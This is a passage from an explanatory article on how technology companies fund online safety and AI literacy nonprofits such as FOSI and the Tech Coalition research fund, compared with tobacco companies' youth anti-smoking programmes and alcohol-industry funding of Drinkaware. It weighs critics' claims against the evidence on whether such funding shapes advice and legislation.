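# Industry funding of online safety and AI literacy nonprofits

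## Who pays for online safety and AI literacy groups

Many of the nonprofits that teach children, parents and teachers to use the internet and artificial intelligence safely take money, services or fees from the companies whose products they give advice about. The money pays for school lessons, parents' guides, conferences and research. Some of it supports digital citizenship education, which teaches pupils to behave safely, lawfully and considerately online. A growing share supports AI literacy, the knowledge and skills people need to use and judge AI systems. In June 2025 the White House (2025) announced that more than 60 organisations had pledged grants, curricula, software or teacher training for AI education over the next four years.

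Critics say industry funding biases the advice these groups give. They argue that the groups focus too much on how users, parents and teachers should behave to prevent harm, and say too little about the obligations of the companies that make the products, such as design rules, safety tests and legal liability. The recipients reply that the money pays for useful work that they control. Tobacco and alcohol companies faced the same criticism before technology companies did.

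### The groups and the forms of payment

The recipients do different kinds of work. Child safety charities write guides and fight abuse. ConnectSafely, in California, advises families and schools, while Britain's Internet Watch Foundation helps platforms find and remove images of child sexual abuse. Parent associations such as the National PTA help companies reach families through schools. Curriculum makers include Sesame Workshop, which produces *Sesame Street*, and the Canadian charity MediaSmarts. Teacher bodies train their members to use AI. Testing institutes, the newest kind of recipient, measure how AI products behave with children. The Qhala Trust in Kenya is building a child-centred benchmark for AI safety.

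*A Glossary of Organizations Tech Firms Work With on Child Online Safety* (Iyer, 2024) lists the partners that five platforms had named before their chief executives testified to the US Senate. Four of the platforms, Discord, TikTok, Meta and Snap, named ConnectSafely. A partnership need not involve payment, though, and the companies' lists do little to show which partners they pay. For example, Google's *Striving to build a safer internet for all* presents ConnectSafely, Sesame Workshop and others as partners but does not mention money.

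How a company pays a group affects what it gets in return. Membership fees buy an ongoing relationship with the group. The Family Online Safety Institute (FOSI), a Washington nonprofit that advises parents and legislators, charges companies with more than 100 employees $40,000, according to its *Membership* page. Sponsorship puts a company's name on an event, a badge or a magazine. A Reuters report published by KSL, *Meta and Google fund US kids' groups* (May 2026), found that Google had paid the children's magazine *Highlights* at least $5 million and that both Google and Meta had sponsored digital safety programmes for the Girl Scouts.

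Project grants pay for one piece of work. OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children's safety*, from November 2026, commits $2 million to a research network that will develop ways to measure AI's risks and opportunities for children. Honoraria are fees for advice. ConnectSafely receives one as a member of Meta's Safety Advisory Council, according to The Next Web's *Meta and Google fund the kids groups they cite back at regulators*. Services in kind include free software and printing. Google gave other charities 250,000 extra copies of a *Highlights* edition it had sponsored.

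Campaign money is the most openly political form of funding, because it backs a position on a particular law. Issue One's *New tax documents detail how Big Tech underwrites advocacy efforts* reports that NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google's parent company and Meta, gave Patriot Voices $580,000 in 2024, more than three quarters of what the group raised that year. Patriot Voices opposes the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill that would let families switch off addictive features and algorithmic recommendations.

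The research fund in the table is a joint venture of the Tech Coalition, an alliance of technology companies against online child sexual abuse, and Safe Online, a global fund with the same aim. Safe Online's *Recap* (2026) gives the research fund's total.

| Funder | Recipient | Form of payment | Known sum | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology companies and trade bodies | FOSI | Membership fees | $15,000 to $40,000 per member | FOSI |
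| Tech Coalition companies | 19 research projects | Project grants | Nearly $3 million since 2020 | Safe Online |
| Google | *Highlights*, Sesame Workshop and others | Sponsorship, free copies | At least $20 million pledged, of which *Highlights* got at least $5 million | Google (the pledge); Reuters (*Highlights*) |
| Meta | National PTA | Sponsorship, services in kind | Services worth $1 million in 2010; no total published | The Next Web |
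| Tobacco companies | Programmes against youth smoking | Programme funding | In the tobacco section | In the tobacco section |
| Alcohol companies | Drinkaware; school lessons | Donations | In the alcohol section | In the alcohol section |
| OpenAI | A coalition on children and AI in California | Campaign money | In the California section | In the California section |
| AI companies | A training academy for teachers | Programme funding | In the teacher training section | In the teacher training section |

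### Why most of the money is hard to trace

Nobody can add up these payments from public records. Google and Meta declined to tell Reuters how much they had paid the children's brands they sponsor, and the National PTA does not publish the total it has received from Meta.

American tax law generally lets these groups choose whether to name their donors. Most tax-exempt groups file an annual return, Form 990, and list their larger contributors on an attachment called Schedule B. The IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organizations returns and applications* explains that a group generally need not show the public its contributors' names or addresses, unless it is a private foundation or political organisation. A child safety charity is normally neither, so it can publish its exact income without disclosing who provided it.

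Some payments still become public, usually through the payer's filings. A tax-exempt payer reports the grants it makes on its own return, which is how NetChoice's gifts became visible, but a company files no such return. ProPublica's *Family Online Safety Institute Us* collects FOSI's filings, which show about $9.6 million of total revenue from 2020 to 2024. Grantable's *Family Online Safety Institute*, which matches grants across tax returns, traces only $116,000 of that, just over 1 per cent, to named funders. Both funders, the Motion Picture Association (a trade body) and a group listed as Mywirelessorg, are tax-exempt.

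Payers and recipients can also classify the same payment differently. Mywirelessorg described its $10,000 payment to FOSI in 2023 as membership dues. FOSI's own return for that year, as reproduced by Intellispect, lists zero membership dues, so FOSI must have recorded the money as contributions or programme revenue. This is not necessarily improper, but a researcher who searched the returns for dues would conclude that FOSI has no paying members.

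Issue One did find a case in which the records name a company. The Stop Child Predators Partnership, a charity that has supported tougher penalties for sexual offenders against children, raised about $125,000 in 2023 and 2024, and 99.9 per cent of it came from Meta.

The broadest list of funded groups is a database that the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group critical of large technology companies, published in August 2021. The project's *Find Out Which Groups Get Big Tech Funding* counts at least 771 American organisations that Google, Facebook or Amazon had funded since 2015, with 58 on all three companies' lists. They range from child protection groups to downtown business associations. The database relies on what the three companies chose to disclose, so it omits any funding they left out. It can also overcount, since the Future of Music Coalition said that Google kept listing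 it after the funding stopped in 2016. The database is useful for checking whether a group has taken money from these companies, but it does not measure how much the group depends on that money.

### Membership: the Family Online Safety Institute

FOSI describes its work as ["enlightened public policy, industry best practices and good digital parenting"]. It publishes advice for parents, surveys families, briefs members of Congress and state legislators, and runs an annual conference. Its income in 2024 was $2.58 million.

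Reuters reported that most of this revenue comes from technology companies, and FOSI's membership prices make that plausible. Trade associations pay $15,000, businesses with fewer than 100 employees pay $20,000, and larger businesses pay $40,000. The membership page showed about 40 members in June 2026, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok. If they all paid the listed price every year, fees would bring in at most about $1.4 million, a little over half of the 2024 revenue. Any sponsorship of FOSI's events would be additional.

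The fee also gives members a role in running the institute. They attend quarterly meetings and join a strategic planning exercise every two years. The board and then the existing members must approve new applicants. Individuals and government agencies cannot join. The same page lists seven company representatives on the board, from Amazon, Apple, Google, Modulate, Nintendo, TikTok and Verizon. Eric Ebenstein, who directs public policy at TikTok, became chair in January 2026.

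Meta is not a member of FOSI, as Reuters reports. The Next Web says that Meta sits on the board, but FOSI's June 2026 list includes it neither among the members nor on the board, and its logo was still missing from FOSI's home page in November. In an earlier, undated statement, FOSI announced that its board had voted to revoke Facebook's membership, that FOSI would give up its own seat on Facebook's Safety Advisory Board, and that Facebook could reapply after eighteen months.

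The Next Web probably made an honest mistake. Antigone Davis, Meta's global head of safety, was on FOSI's board, and ProPublica's copies of the filings show that she left in March 2020. The biography on FOSI's *Antigone Davis* page still says she is a member.

The reason given in the statement is reports of a disinformation campaign that had caused unwarranted fear among students, teachers and parents. The statement does not name the campaign, but the description fits an Associated Press story in Fortune (2022), which relayed a report that Meta had hired a Republican consulting firm, Targeted Victory, to turn the public against TikTok.

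So an industry-funded group can punish a funder, even a large one. FOSI could afford to lose the money. At the current membership price, a corporate member supplies about 1.5 per cent of its revenue, and revenue rose slightly from 2021 to 2022. The Stop Child Predators Partnership, which gets practically all of its money from Meta, could not have done the same and survived. The dispute was also between members. Ebenstein had joined the board in September 2021, so if the vote followed the 2022 reports, the board that took it probably included an executive of the company under attack. Expelling one member for misconduct towards another is much easier than supporting a legal duty that would bind them all. FOSI's independence from any single company is fairly well established, but the expulsion is little evidence either way about its independence from the industry as a whole.

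### Project grants: the Tech Coalition Safe Online Research Fund

A research grant gives the funder less influence over the result. The Tech Coalition Safe Online Research Fund, which began in 2020, pays universities and charities to study child sexual exploitation online. Its projects have studied grooming, offenders' behaviour, parents' awareness and the strain on content moderators. Safe Online says the three teams that won grants in 2026, worth over $240,000 in total, keep full independence over their research.

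The companies have more say at an earlier stage. Safe Online and Tech Coalition members together chose the priorities for 2026 (AI companions, grooming in games, and networks that exploit children for sadistic ends). An advisory group has helped to define research needs, set the selection criteria and assess applications. Safe Online's list of people who have served on the group includes staff of Google, Facebook, Amazon, TikTok and Microsoft, as well as academics and representatives of UNICEF and child protection groups. The Tech Coalition answers to a board of senior staff from its member companies, according to its *Annual transparency report 2025*. Three people on that board, from Google, Microsoft and Roblox, also served on FOSI's board in 2024.

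A funder that cannot change a study's findings may still decide what gets studied. Researchers and company staff discussed this openly when they met at Google in September 2026. One grant recipient said that estimates of how common a harm is on platforms carry more weight when they come from outside the industry. Participants said that evaluations of whether safety tools work tend to stay inside companies, partly because the data are sensitive and partly because outside research is slow. Those are real obstacles, but a legislator weighing a design rule would want that kind of evaluation.

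The simplest version of the critics' complaint, that industry funds work telling parents to be more careful, also fits the fund poorly. One of its projects, at the University of Kent, studied how to deter searches for abuse material on Google Search, which concerns how a product responds to misuse. Another examined the psychological harm of moderation work.

### The critics' argument and the replies

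Critics of the funding mostly want laws to regulate the companies. "We want regulation, oversight, and public accountability," said Sacha Haworth, who directs the Tech Oversight Project (2026), a campaign group, in a statement about company-funded events for Safer Internet Day. The Tech Transparency Project says that Meta's grants to parent and safety groups lend its products "a sheen of expert approval". Nora Kenworthy, a public health researcher at the University of Washington Bothell, told Reuters that companies use such gifts to manage their reputations, and that soda and tobacco companies made similar gifts.

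Sesame Workshop said that Google had no say over its digital well-being materials, although Google executives gave advice before the work began. FOSI describes a "balanced approach" that brings companies, governments and charities together, and it considers promoting better industry practice part of its job. The companies present the partnerships as one part of their safety work. Google told Reuters that it builds strong safeguards and puts families in charge. When OpenAI joined FOSI in June 2026, it said that it wanted to keep learning from experts, according to FOSI's announcement, *The Family Online Safety Institute Welcomes OpenAI as Newest Member* (2026), which also noted that the company had called for youth AI safety rules that include accountability.

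The critics' complaint assumes that money changes what a group says, that the changed message shifts public attention from the product to its users, and that this shift weakens pressure for developer obligations.

One link can hold while another fails. Even if Google's money does explain why a magazine tells children to put their phones away at night, parents who read the advice might still blame the app, and might even blame it more after trying to enforce the rule. Tiffany Munzer, lead author of the American Academy of Pediatrics' 2026 guidelines on digital media, told Reuters that sponsored lessons on data collection and scam messages were important for families, but that companies still needed to remove features such as algorithmic recommendations. The third link fails if most people reason as she does, but it may well hold if parents or legislators have limited attention.

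### Other explanations for the same pattern

A funded group that talks mainly about users' behaviour looks like a group that money has changed. It may be something else.

Companies may be choosing to fund groups that already agree with them. A charity that has always believed in parental guidance would be an obvious partner for a company that prefers guidance to regulation. In that case the charity has not changed its position for money, but this only partly answers the critics. If groups that favour guidance get more money, they can hire staff, print more lessons and appear at more hearings, while groups that favour liability stay small. The funding then changes the mix of advice the public hears without changing any group's views.

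Self-censorship is harder to see than direct interference. A director who hopes to renew a grant may drop a sentence about addictive design before anyone objects to it. The company and the group can then both say truthfully that the group wrote every word without interference, even though the money changed the message. An independence clause is a contract term that lets a recipient publish and criticise without the funder's approval. It removes the funder's veto but does not stop a recipient from censoring itself out of worry about next year's budget.

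Educators also focus on users out of professional habit, because users are the people they teach. A teacher can explain passwords to a class of ten-year-olds but can't redesign a recommendation algorithm. If this habit fully explains what educators teach, those who take no company money will produce much the same lessons, and cutting off the funding would mostly change the number of lessons.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

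Internal documents are the best evidence of what a company wanted. Reuters found a 2018 draft in which Facebook researchers, discussing accusations of addictive design, suggested an alliance in which a third party could "vouch for the thoroughness" of the company's approach. Meta says it did not act on the idea. Such documents can show a motive or a request without showing that anything changed. The absence of a documented request does not prove that a nonprofit is independent, because it may censor itself without being asked.

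In content analysis, researchers sort texts or lessons into categories by fixed rules and count them. They can use it to test whether funded lessons cover users more and design less than other lessons do. To distinguish the effect of money from the habits of educators, they need to compare funded lessons with a matched set from unfunded groups. Even a clear difference could arise because funders chose groups that already taught this way.

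To test for selection, in which companies fund groups that already agree with them, researchers need to follow the same group before and after funding starts or stops. If the group held its position long before the first payment, selection is the better explanation. If its position changed soon after the payment, and similar unfunded groups kept theirs, the case that funding influenced the group is much stronger. Researchers can also study groups that give up funding, such as the National PTA, which decided not to seek renewed funding from Meta for 2026. The timing can still be misleading, because the scandal that ends a sponsorship may also change a group's views on regulation.

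Randomized trials are the best way to test the second link. A researcher randomly assigns people to read a message about either user responsibility or product design, then asks whom they hold responsible for a harm and which laws they would support. Random assignment prevents people's choice of what to read from skewing the results. These trials measure opinion, usually soon after the reading, and don't show whether a change in opinion would affect how legislators vote.

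The third link is the hardest to test because researchers can't randomly assign sponsored lessons to some legislatures and not others. They can only compare places and periods in which other lobbying was also going on, or look for legislators who cited a funded group when they dropped a rule. Technology is especially difficult to study because, as *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) points out, the industry that might face regulation controls the data researchers need to study its products and has long been a major funder of their field.

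## Tobacco companies' programmes against youth smoking

Lawsuits in the 1990s forced American tobacco companies to release internal documents, which researchers have used to study why the companies paid for programmes that discouraged children from smoking. Franklin Dryden of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade association, said the objective of a programme planned in 1979 was a "media event" that "promises a lot but produces little". The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *November Tobacco Smoke Alarm Sounds…* takes the remark from a 1996 *Washington Post* article.

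In 1982 the Tobacco Institute drafted a proposal for a youth programme. The SourceWatch wiki page *Proposal for an industry youth program* quotes the objectives, which were to stop the industry's image getting worse, "reverse political trends" and win recognition from officials and public service groups. In the draft, the Institute also complained that health authorities' programmes portrayed smoking as "unhealthy" and "repugnant".

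The resulting programme, Responsible Living, began in September 1984. The Institute and the National Association of State Boards of Education produced *Helping Youth Decide*, a booklet for parents and teenagers. According to Multinational Monitor's *Smoking Guns I*, the booklet gave advice on talking freely about "adult decisions" and contained nothing specific to smoking.

### What the programmes taught

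Later programmes did mention cigarettes, mostly as something for adults. Lorillard's slogan was "Tobacco is Whacko if You're a Teen". R.J. Reynolds offered schools study guides that taught pupils how to refuse when friends pressed them. Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, ran television advertisements called "Think. Don't Smoke" from 1998 to 2002, in which confident young people gave their reasons for not smoking. Other Philip Morris advertisements told parents to talk to their children.

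The programmes used user-responsibility messages, meaning advice that treats harm as something users, parents or teachers prevent by behaving well. These messages left out the companies' own advertising and most of what makes cigarettes dangerous. In 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler, ruling in the federal government's case against the companies, found that they never advised parents to stop smoking themselves or to tell their children that smoking kills more than 400,000 people a year. A 2023 fact sheet from Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an advocacy group, quotes both findings.

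The fact sheet also cites a 1992 analysis by DiFranza and McAfee of the Tobacco Institute programme "Tobacco: Helping Youth Say No". They concluded that the programme would lead more children to use tobacco, because it presented smoking as a forbidden fruit and a badge of maturity and was not honest about addiction and death. They based this prediction on the content of the lessons, so it needed testing against pupils' behaviour.

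### What the companies wanted

The main study of the companies' motives, *Tobacco industry youth smoking prevention programs* (Landman, Ling and Glantz, 2002), analysed nearly 500 industry documents. It found no evidence that the programmes had ever discussed nicotine addiction or the other dangers of smoking. The programmes often stressed that smoking was an adult choice. In one document, the Tobacco Institute hoped that this theme "might prevent or delay further regulation of the tobacco industry".

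In the mid-1980s the Tobacco Institute asked its lobbyists to rate the youth programmes as a legislative tool. In a 1991 document, Philip Morris wrote that the programmes would succeed if legislators introduced and passed fewer restrictions on its sales and marketing, and if they passed laws that favoured the industry. *Tobacco industry youth anti-smoking programs designed to promote the industry, study shows* (2002), UCSF's summary of the research, says that researchers found detailed assessments of publicity and legislation but no industry study of whether the programmes reduced youth smoking.

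The companies also collected information about the participants' social habits, aspirations and attitudes to smoking, which is much the same information a cigarette marketer would want. Landman and her co-authors concluded that the programmes did more harm than good to tobacco control, and that the industry should not be allowed to run or directly fund them. These conclusions did not depend on proof that anyone had used the information for marketing.

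In a 1991 discussion paper quoted by Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, the Tobacco Institute said its youth programme helped to discourage restrictions on advertising by reinforcing the belief that peer pressure, rather than advertising, caused youth smoking. The Institute also hoped to seize the political centre by "forcing the anti-smokers to an extreme". In a draft speech from 1995, the president of Philip Morris warned of severe marketing restrictions unless the company acted fast to "project that sense of industry responsibility".

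### The companies' defence

*Stay away from them until you're old enough to make a decision* (Wakefield, McLeod and Perry, 2006) examined testimony by tobacco companies' employees and expert witnesses in 29 lawsuits from 1992 to 2002. The witnesses said that parents and friends were the main influences on whether children smoked, and that the companies were serious about prevention. Carolyn Levy, who ran Philip Morris's youth programmes, testified that she and the chief executive had agreed it would be "okay" if the programmes' success shrank the cigarette market.

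Philip Morris's chief executive, Mike Szymanczyk, also answered the complaint about health messages. He testified that schools already taught the health risks well, and that research had not found this knowledge to predict whether adolescents smoked. The company had therefore chosen to concentrate on parents and peers. The three researchers accept that parents and peers matter, but the companies ignored marketing, price and mistaken beliefs about risk, which also matter.

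Probably the most believable argument came from David Townsend, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, who said that under-age smoking was bad for business because governments responded by restricting how companies could market to adults. A company that reasoned this way could sincerely want fewer children to smoke. But it would also have good reason to count bills in state legislatures, as Philip Morris did, and would get much of the benefit merely by appearing to act.

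The companies measured how many schools and children the programmes reached, how much they spent, and whether children understood the message, but the witnesses could describe no serious test of the effect on smoking. Levy conceded under questioning that the goal was to keep children from starting until they were adults and could make "a free choice to smoke". Perry, one of the study's authors, had been an expert witness for Minnesota against Philip Morris, but the study quotes the testimony, so readers can judge it for themselves.

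The internal documents cannot show what share of the staff were cynical, because they are a selected record. Plaintiffs' lawyers asked for material that would help them win, and researchers then searched it for particular subjects. A public affairs officer who wants a budget will naturally describe a programme by its political value, while a colleague who hoped that fewer children would smoke may have left no memo. *Avoiding “Truth”* (Mandel, Bialous and Glantz, 2006) points out that Philip Morris also destroyed e-mails about its youth programmes.

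This objection does little to explain the missing evaluations, because a company accused of running sham programmes had a strong incentive to bring to court any study showing that they worked. Judge Kessler heard both the companies and the government, and still found that internal documents suggested the programmes had been designed "for public relations rather than efficacy", which is unusually strong evidence of corporate motive.

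### "Think. Don't Smoke" and "truth"

In February 2000, the American Legacy Foundation, a nonprofit created under the states' 1998 settlement with the tobacco companies, launched "truth", a rival campaign to "Think. Don't Smoke". The "truth" advertisements showed rebellious teenagers confronting the industry about its marketing and the deaths it caused, whereas "Think. Don't Smoke" focused on the young person's decision about smoking.

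*Getting to the truth* (Farrelly, Healton and colleagues, 2002) compared the "truth" advertisements with those of Philip Morris. Young people who had seen the "truth" advertisements were consistently more likely to hold anti-tobacco attitudes and beliefs. Those who had seen the Philip Morris advertisements were generally no more likely to hold them, and were more likely to be open to smoking.

*Getting to the Truth*, a companion report (Farrelly, Davis, Yarsevich and four co-authors, 2002), describes the national telephone surveys behind the comparison. Interviewers reached 3,439 people aged 12 to 17 just before "truth" began and another 6,233 about ten months into the campaign. By then 75 per cent of this age group could recall a specific "truth" advertisement and 66 per cent one from "Think. Don't Smoke". Young people liked "truth" about equally whether or not they smoked. "Think. Don't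 Smoke" appealed least to smokers and those open to smoking, who were the most important groups to reach.

Levy replied that the company had "rigorously tested" its advertisements and used them only if more than 90 per cent of test participants said they clearly communicated a no-smoking message. California Healthline's *Philip Morris Anti-Smoking Ads Do Not Work, Could Undermine Other Prevention Efforts* adds that in the foundation's own surveys, 70 to 80 per cent of young people thought the advertisements would probably or definitely persuade a friend not to smoke. Neither figure measures whether the advertisements kept young people from smoking.

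The 2002 result does not prove harm. The two surveys sampled different people, so they can't show whether an individual became more open to smoking after seeing an advertisement. Teenagers already curious about cigarettes may pay more attention to advertisements about them. "Think. Don't Smoke" was also on the air before the first survey, so there was no measurement from before the campaign.

The comparison also involved a conflict of interest, because the foundation that ran "truth" paid for the surveys and its president, Cheryl Healton, co-authored both papers. Some of the reasons for distrusting research funded by Philip Morris therefore apply here too.

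Davis, Farrelly and colleagues (2009), in *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs*, improved on this by following the same pupils from 2000 to 2002. Of the 34,740 pupils they surveyed in 83 schools, 16,327 completed all three rounds, and they gave extra weight to those who resembled the pupils who dropped out. They also adjusted for television viewing, risk-taking, smokers among family and friends, and other differences. To see whether the campaigns came before a change, they looked at pupils who did not smoke, or did not intend to, at the start.

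The table shows the odds ratios they reported, which compare the odds for pupils who often recalled seeing a campaign with the odds for those who rarely or never did. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio of 0.75 means that the odds are a quarter lower.

| What changed by the final survey | Frequent recall of "truth" | Frequent recall of "Think. Don't Smoke" |
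|---|---|---|
| Intended to smoke soon | 0.48 | 1.76 |
| Expected to be smoking in five years | 0.62 | No significant link |
| Became open to smoking on a combined measure | 0.78 | No significant link |
| Intended to smoke within a year, or if a friend offered | No significant link | No significant link |
| Had smoked in the past 30 days | 0.75 | No significant link |
| Had smoked on at least 20 of the past 30 days | 0.73 | No significant link |

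The figure of 1.76 is the only bad result for Philip Morris in the table. Pupils who recalled its campaign were no more likely to start smoking. They also did not become more open to smoking on the combined measure, so the study does not clearly reproduce the 2002 finding. If the advertisements caused the link with intending to smoke soon, one might expect it to be stronger for frequent than for moderate recall, but it was not significantly so. Among pupils at low risk, those who often recalled the campaign were more likely to disapprove of smoking by people their age.

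Davis and colleagues set out to run an experiment, randomly assigning matched communities to receive extra "truth" advertising or not. The extra advertising made only a modest difference to awareness, and the communities did not differ significantly in smoking or attitudes, though with only seven communities a real effect could easily have gone undetected. The researchers then compared individuals by what they remembered. Pupils who remember an advertisement may again differ from those who forget it, so the favourable results for "truth" have this weakness too.

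### Advertisements aimed at parents

In *Effect of televised, tobacco company-funded smoking prevention advertising on youth smoking-related beliefs*, Wakefield, Terry-McElrath and colleagues (2006) avoided the memory problem by using commercial television ratings to estimate how many tobacco-funded prevention advertisements the average young person saw in each of 75 American media markets. They matched these estimates to school surveys of 103,172 students from 1999 to 2002. According to a press release from the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, they adjusted for cigarette prices, smoke-free laws and other anti-smoking advertising.

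Advertisements aimed at young people had little relation to what students believed or did. But among students in grades 10 and 12 (roughly ages 15 to 18), each additional viewing of an advertisement aimed at parents over the previous four months was associated with 12 per cent higher odds of having smoked in the past 30 days. Each viewing was also associated with similar increases in intentions to smoke and approval of smoking, and with a weaker belief that smoking is harmful.

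If a quarter of students smoked, odds 12 per cent higher would raise that to about 27 per cent. This is a large effect for one viewing of a television advertisement, which is some reason to suspect that something else is involved.

The ratings cover a whole market, so the researchers knew how much advertising the average young person in an area could have seen, but not what any one student watched. Areas with more of these advertisements may also have differed in ways that prices and laws don't capture. Companies also choose where to run campaigns. *Harmful Marketing* (2025), a review, describes an industry campaign for parents that ran in states considering restrictions on marketing to young people. If states consider restrictions because their teenagers smoke a lot, smoking will be higher where the campaigns run, even if the campaigns have no effect.

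Older teenagers may also have reacted against the suggestion that their parents should lecture them, in which case the advertisements did harm. The study can't show which explanation is right. A Philip Morris spokesman declined to comment on the study's validity, according to HealthDay's *Big Tobacco's Anti-Smoking Ads Boost Teen Smoking*.

Together, these studies contain very little evidence that Philip Morris's advertisements prevented smoking. The evidence that they encouraged it is weaker than the critics' summaries suggest. A 2012 report by the US Surgeon General, the federal government's leading spokesman on public health, went somewhat further. It found that the industry had provided no evidence that its programmes worked, and that internal documents and published studies indicated they are "ineffective or serve to promote smoking among youth".

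### Life Skills Training

The companies chose the message in most of these programmes, so the programmes show what the industry wanted children to hear, but not whether money changes what an independent group says. Life Skills Training is closer to the technology cases because Gilbert Botvin, an outside researcher at Cornell University, developed it, and government grants paid for the first trials. In 1997 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) named it as one of two school programmes with evidence that they reduced tobacco use.

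Mandel and colleagues traced how two tobacco companies came to promote Life Skills Training. In 1998 a proposed settlement that would have protected the industry from future lawsuits collapsed, and the companies formed a task force on youth smoking. Its members agreed that advertising did not significantly influence whether children smoked. They chose Life Skills Training as "the vehicle that meets and exceeds all of our objectives". The proposed budget of around $10 million included $5.8 million to influence decision-makers and about $3.3 million to train teachers.

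R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard held back, but Philip Morris and Brown & Williamson went ahead and hired APCO, a public affairs firm, to get the lessons into schools. West Virginia accepted $4.5 million over three years. When the state's superintendent of schools, Henry Marockie, first told teachers about the "special funds", he did not say where they came from. He later chaired an advisory board on the programme, and the companies paid him for this through the firm they had hired to evaluate the lessons. By 2004 Philip Morris had given more than $26 million to schools in 23 states.

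Botvin was wary of being associated with the tobacco companies, and Philip Morris's staff noted that he did not want the company to pay directly for marketing. The company bought at least one magazine advertisement for the programme without putting its name on it. The companies seem to have chosen lessons that already suited them rather than altered the lessons. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Buying Innocence by Association* reports that Brennan Moran, a Tobacco Institute spokeswoman, had defended the industry's support for outside groups in similar terms. She said the practice was a problem only for people who saw the industry as "one that shouldn't help groups promote a message that coincides with ours".

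APCO selected schools as well. If officials expressed concern about tobacco money, it did not invite them to apply.

Even if the lessons were sound, one benefit to the companies was the CDC's reputation. Their own evaluators reported that the federal endorsement helped schools manage controversy and made the programme "safe" to recommend. But the CDC had also endorsed Project Towards No Tobacco Use, which dealt only with tobacco and cost $16 per pupil a year, against $42 for the programme they chose. The endorsement therefore can't explain why the companies chose one programme over the other.

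The content of Life Skills Training probably explains why tobacco companies supported it. Only three of its twelve units focused mainly on tobacco, and the rest dealt with matters such as self-esteem, anxiety and peer pressure. The advertising unit taught pupils to resist persuasion but did not cover the industry's long history of marketing to young people. Corky Newton, a vice president at Brown & Williamson, told colleagues in 2000 that they needn't agree with everything in the programmes they sponsored. She wrote that the research behind such programmes did not blame advertising, "nor does it indict tobacco company behavior".

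The 1998 settlement promised the states about $200 billion over 25 years, and some planned to spend part of it on preventing smoking. In a 1999 presentation, Philip Morris proposed moving prevention away from campaigns that highlighted the industry's behaviour and towards "positive youth development", in which the industry could be a partner. By 2001 the company was offering states matching grants of up to $1 million, hoping they would add Life Skills Training to their own budgets. Any settlement money spent on these lessons would be unavailable for advertisements like those in the "truth" campaign.

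The strategy is well documented, but Mandel and colleagues could not determine how much settlement money, if any, went to the programme as a result. They worked from documents and did not interview the people involved.

It is also unclear whether the lessons worked in these schools. The companies' evaluators found that smoking increased after the first year and again after the second, when 12 per cent of the national sample and 11 per cent of the West Virginia pupils had smoked in the past 30 days. But children smoke more as they get older, so the lessons might still have slowed the increase. The evaluators could have checked this against the 547 pupils they surveyed as a control group, but they did not report the comparison because they considered the groups too different. A Philip Morris official called the lack of control groups "the most important methodological issue". The firm never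 published its results, and the companies kept promoting the programme.

Mandel and colleagues argue that the companies benefited whether or not the lessons worked, which is true of the publicity. If the lessons did work, though, the pupils benefited too. The harm would then come from what the states failed to buy, and measuring it would require knowing how they would otherwise have spent the money. *Cost and Threshold Analysis of the FinishIt Campaign to Prevent Youth Smoking* cites an estimate that the "truth" campaign kept more than 450,000 young people from smoking over four years, which suggests the loss could be large. But a state that turned down Life Skills Training might have spent the money on something unrelated to smoking, such as roads.

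### Juul's school lessons

In 2018 Juul Labs, then the leading American maker of e-cigarettes, began offering schools a prevention programme, with $10,000 for districts that used it. In a review published that year and summarised in CDC's *Evidence Brief*, Liu and Halpern-Felsher found that the lessons did not name Juul's products or discuss the industry's part in promoting tobacco to young people. The lessons used mindfulness exercises, which had no scientific evidence of effectiveness. The reviewers considered it good practice to use pupils as peer leaders, which the lessons did not do.

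Juul's name is strikingly absent from the lessons it paid for, much as cigarette marketing was absent from the earlier programmes. But a review of one company's curriculum can't show that the funding caused the omission, or that the lessons did any harm. Juul ended the programme after bad publicity and opposition from public health groups.

### The effect on opinion and law

The first step in the critics' argument is that money changes what a group says. Tobacco programmes offer little evidence of this, because the companies mostly wrote their own messages or promoted lessons that already suited them. According to testimony, a Chicago church programme that had worked on guns, gangs and drugs added smoking after Brown & Williamson funded it. The money did change what that programme covered, but not in the way critics worry about.

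The second link, from the message to public attitudes, has more support. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids cites a 2009 study in which young people who recalled "Think. Don't Smoke" had more favourable attitudes towards cigarette companies, and these attitudes strengthened even after the campaign ended. The result again depends on what people remembered, and liking the companies is not quite the same as blaming smokers or opposing a law.

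The evidence for the third link, from attitudes to law, consists of the companies' intentions and their lobbyists' opinions. *It doesn't seem to make sense for a company that sells cigarettes* (2017) credits the programmes with forestalling effective laws and preventing the enforcement of existing ones. The Surgeon General was more careful, saying that favourable attitudes "could help to limit the industry's legal liability" and get its views on legislation heard. None of these studies compares similar legislatures with and without a youth programme, or separates the programmes' effects from those of the industry's campaign donations and direct lobbying. The companies still had to sign the 1998 settlement, fourteen years after Responsible Living began.

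A Philip Morris executive testified in 2005 that the company had spent $657 million on youth smoking prevention since 1998. It budgeted $110 million for this work in 2003 and spent more than $7.1 billion on sales incentives and promotion that year. By then, the company was also using the programmes to show judges and juries that it took the problem seriously.

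## Alcohol companies, Drinkaware and school lessons on drinking

Alcohol companies in Britain and Ireland pay charities to advise the public about drinking, and some also supply lessons to schools. These charities have their own staff and trustees, so they are more like the nonprofits that technology companies fund than most of the tobacco programmes were.

Their message is also harder to judge than that of an anti-smoking lesson, because Britain's chief medical officers advise adults who drink to keep to 14 units a week, about six pints of ordinary beer, rather than to avoid alcohol altogether. A charity that teaches moderation may be following that advice, serving its funders, or both.

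### The charities and their funders

Britain's Drinkaware began in 2004 as a website of the Portman Group, which alcohol producers fund. It became a separate charity in 2007, after the industry and several government agencies signed an agreement, as Maani Hessari, van Schalkwyk and colleagues (2019) explain in *Alcohol Industry CSR Organisations*.

Drinkaware still gets almost all of its income from alcohol producers, retailers and hospitality businesses, which gave £5.67 million of its £6.17 million in 2025, or 92 per cent, according to its *Annual Trustees’ Report 2025*. The 124 funders include Heineken, Tesco and the pub chain JD Wetherspoon. Like FOSI, Drinkaware could probably afford to lose one funder but not the whole industry.

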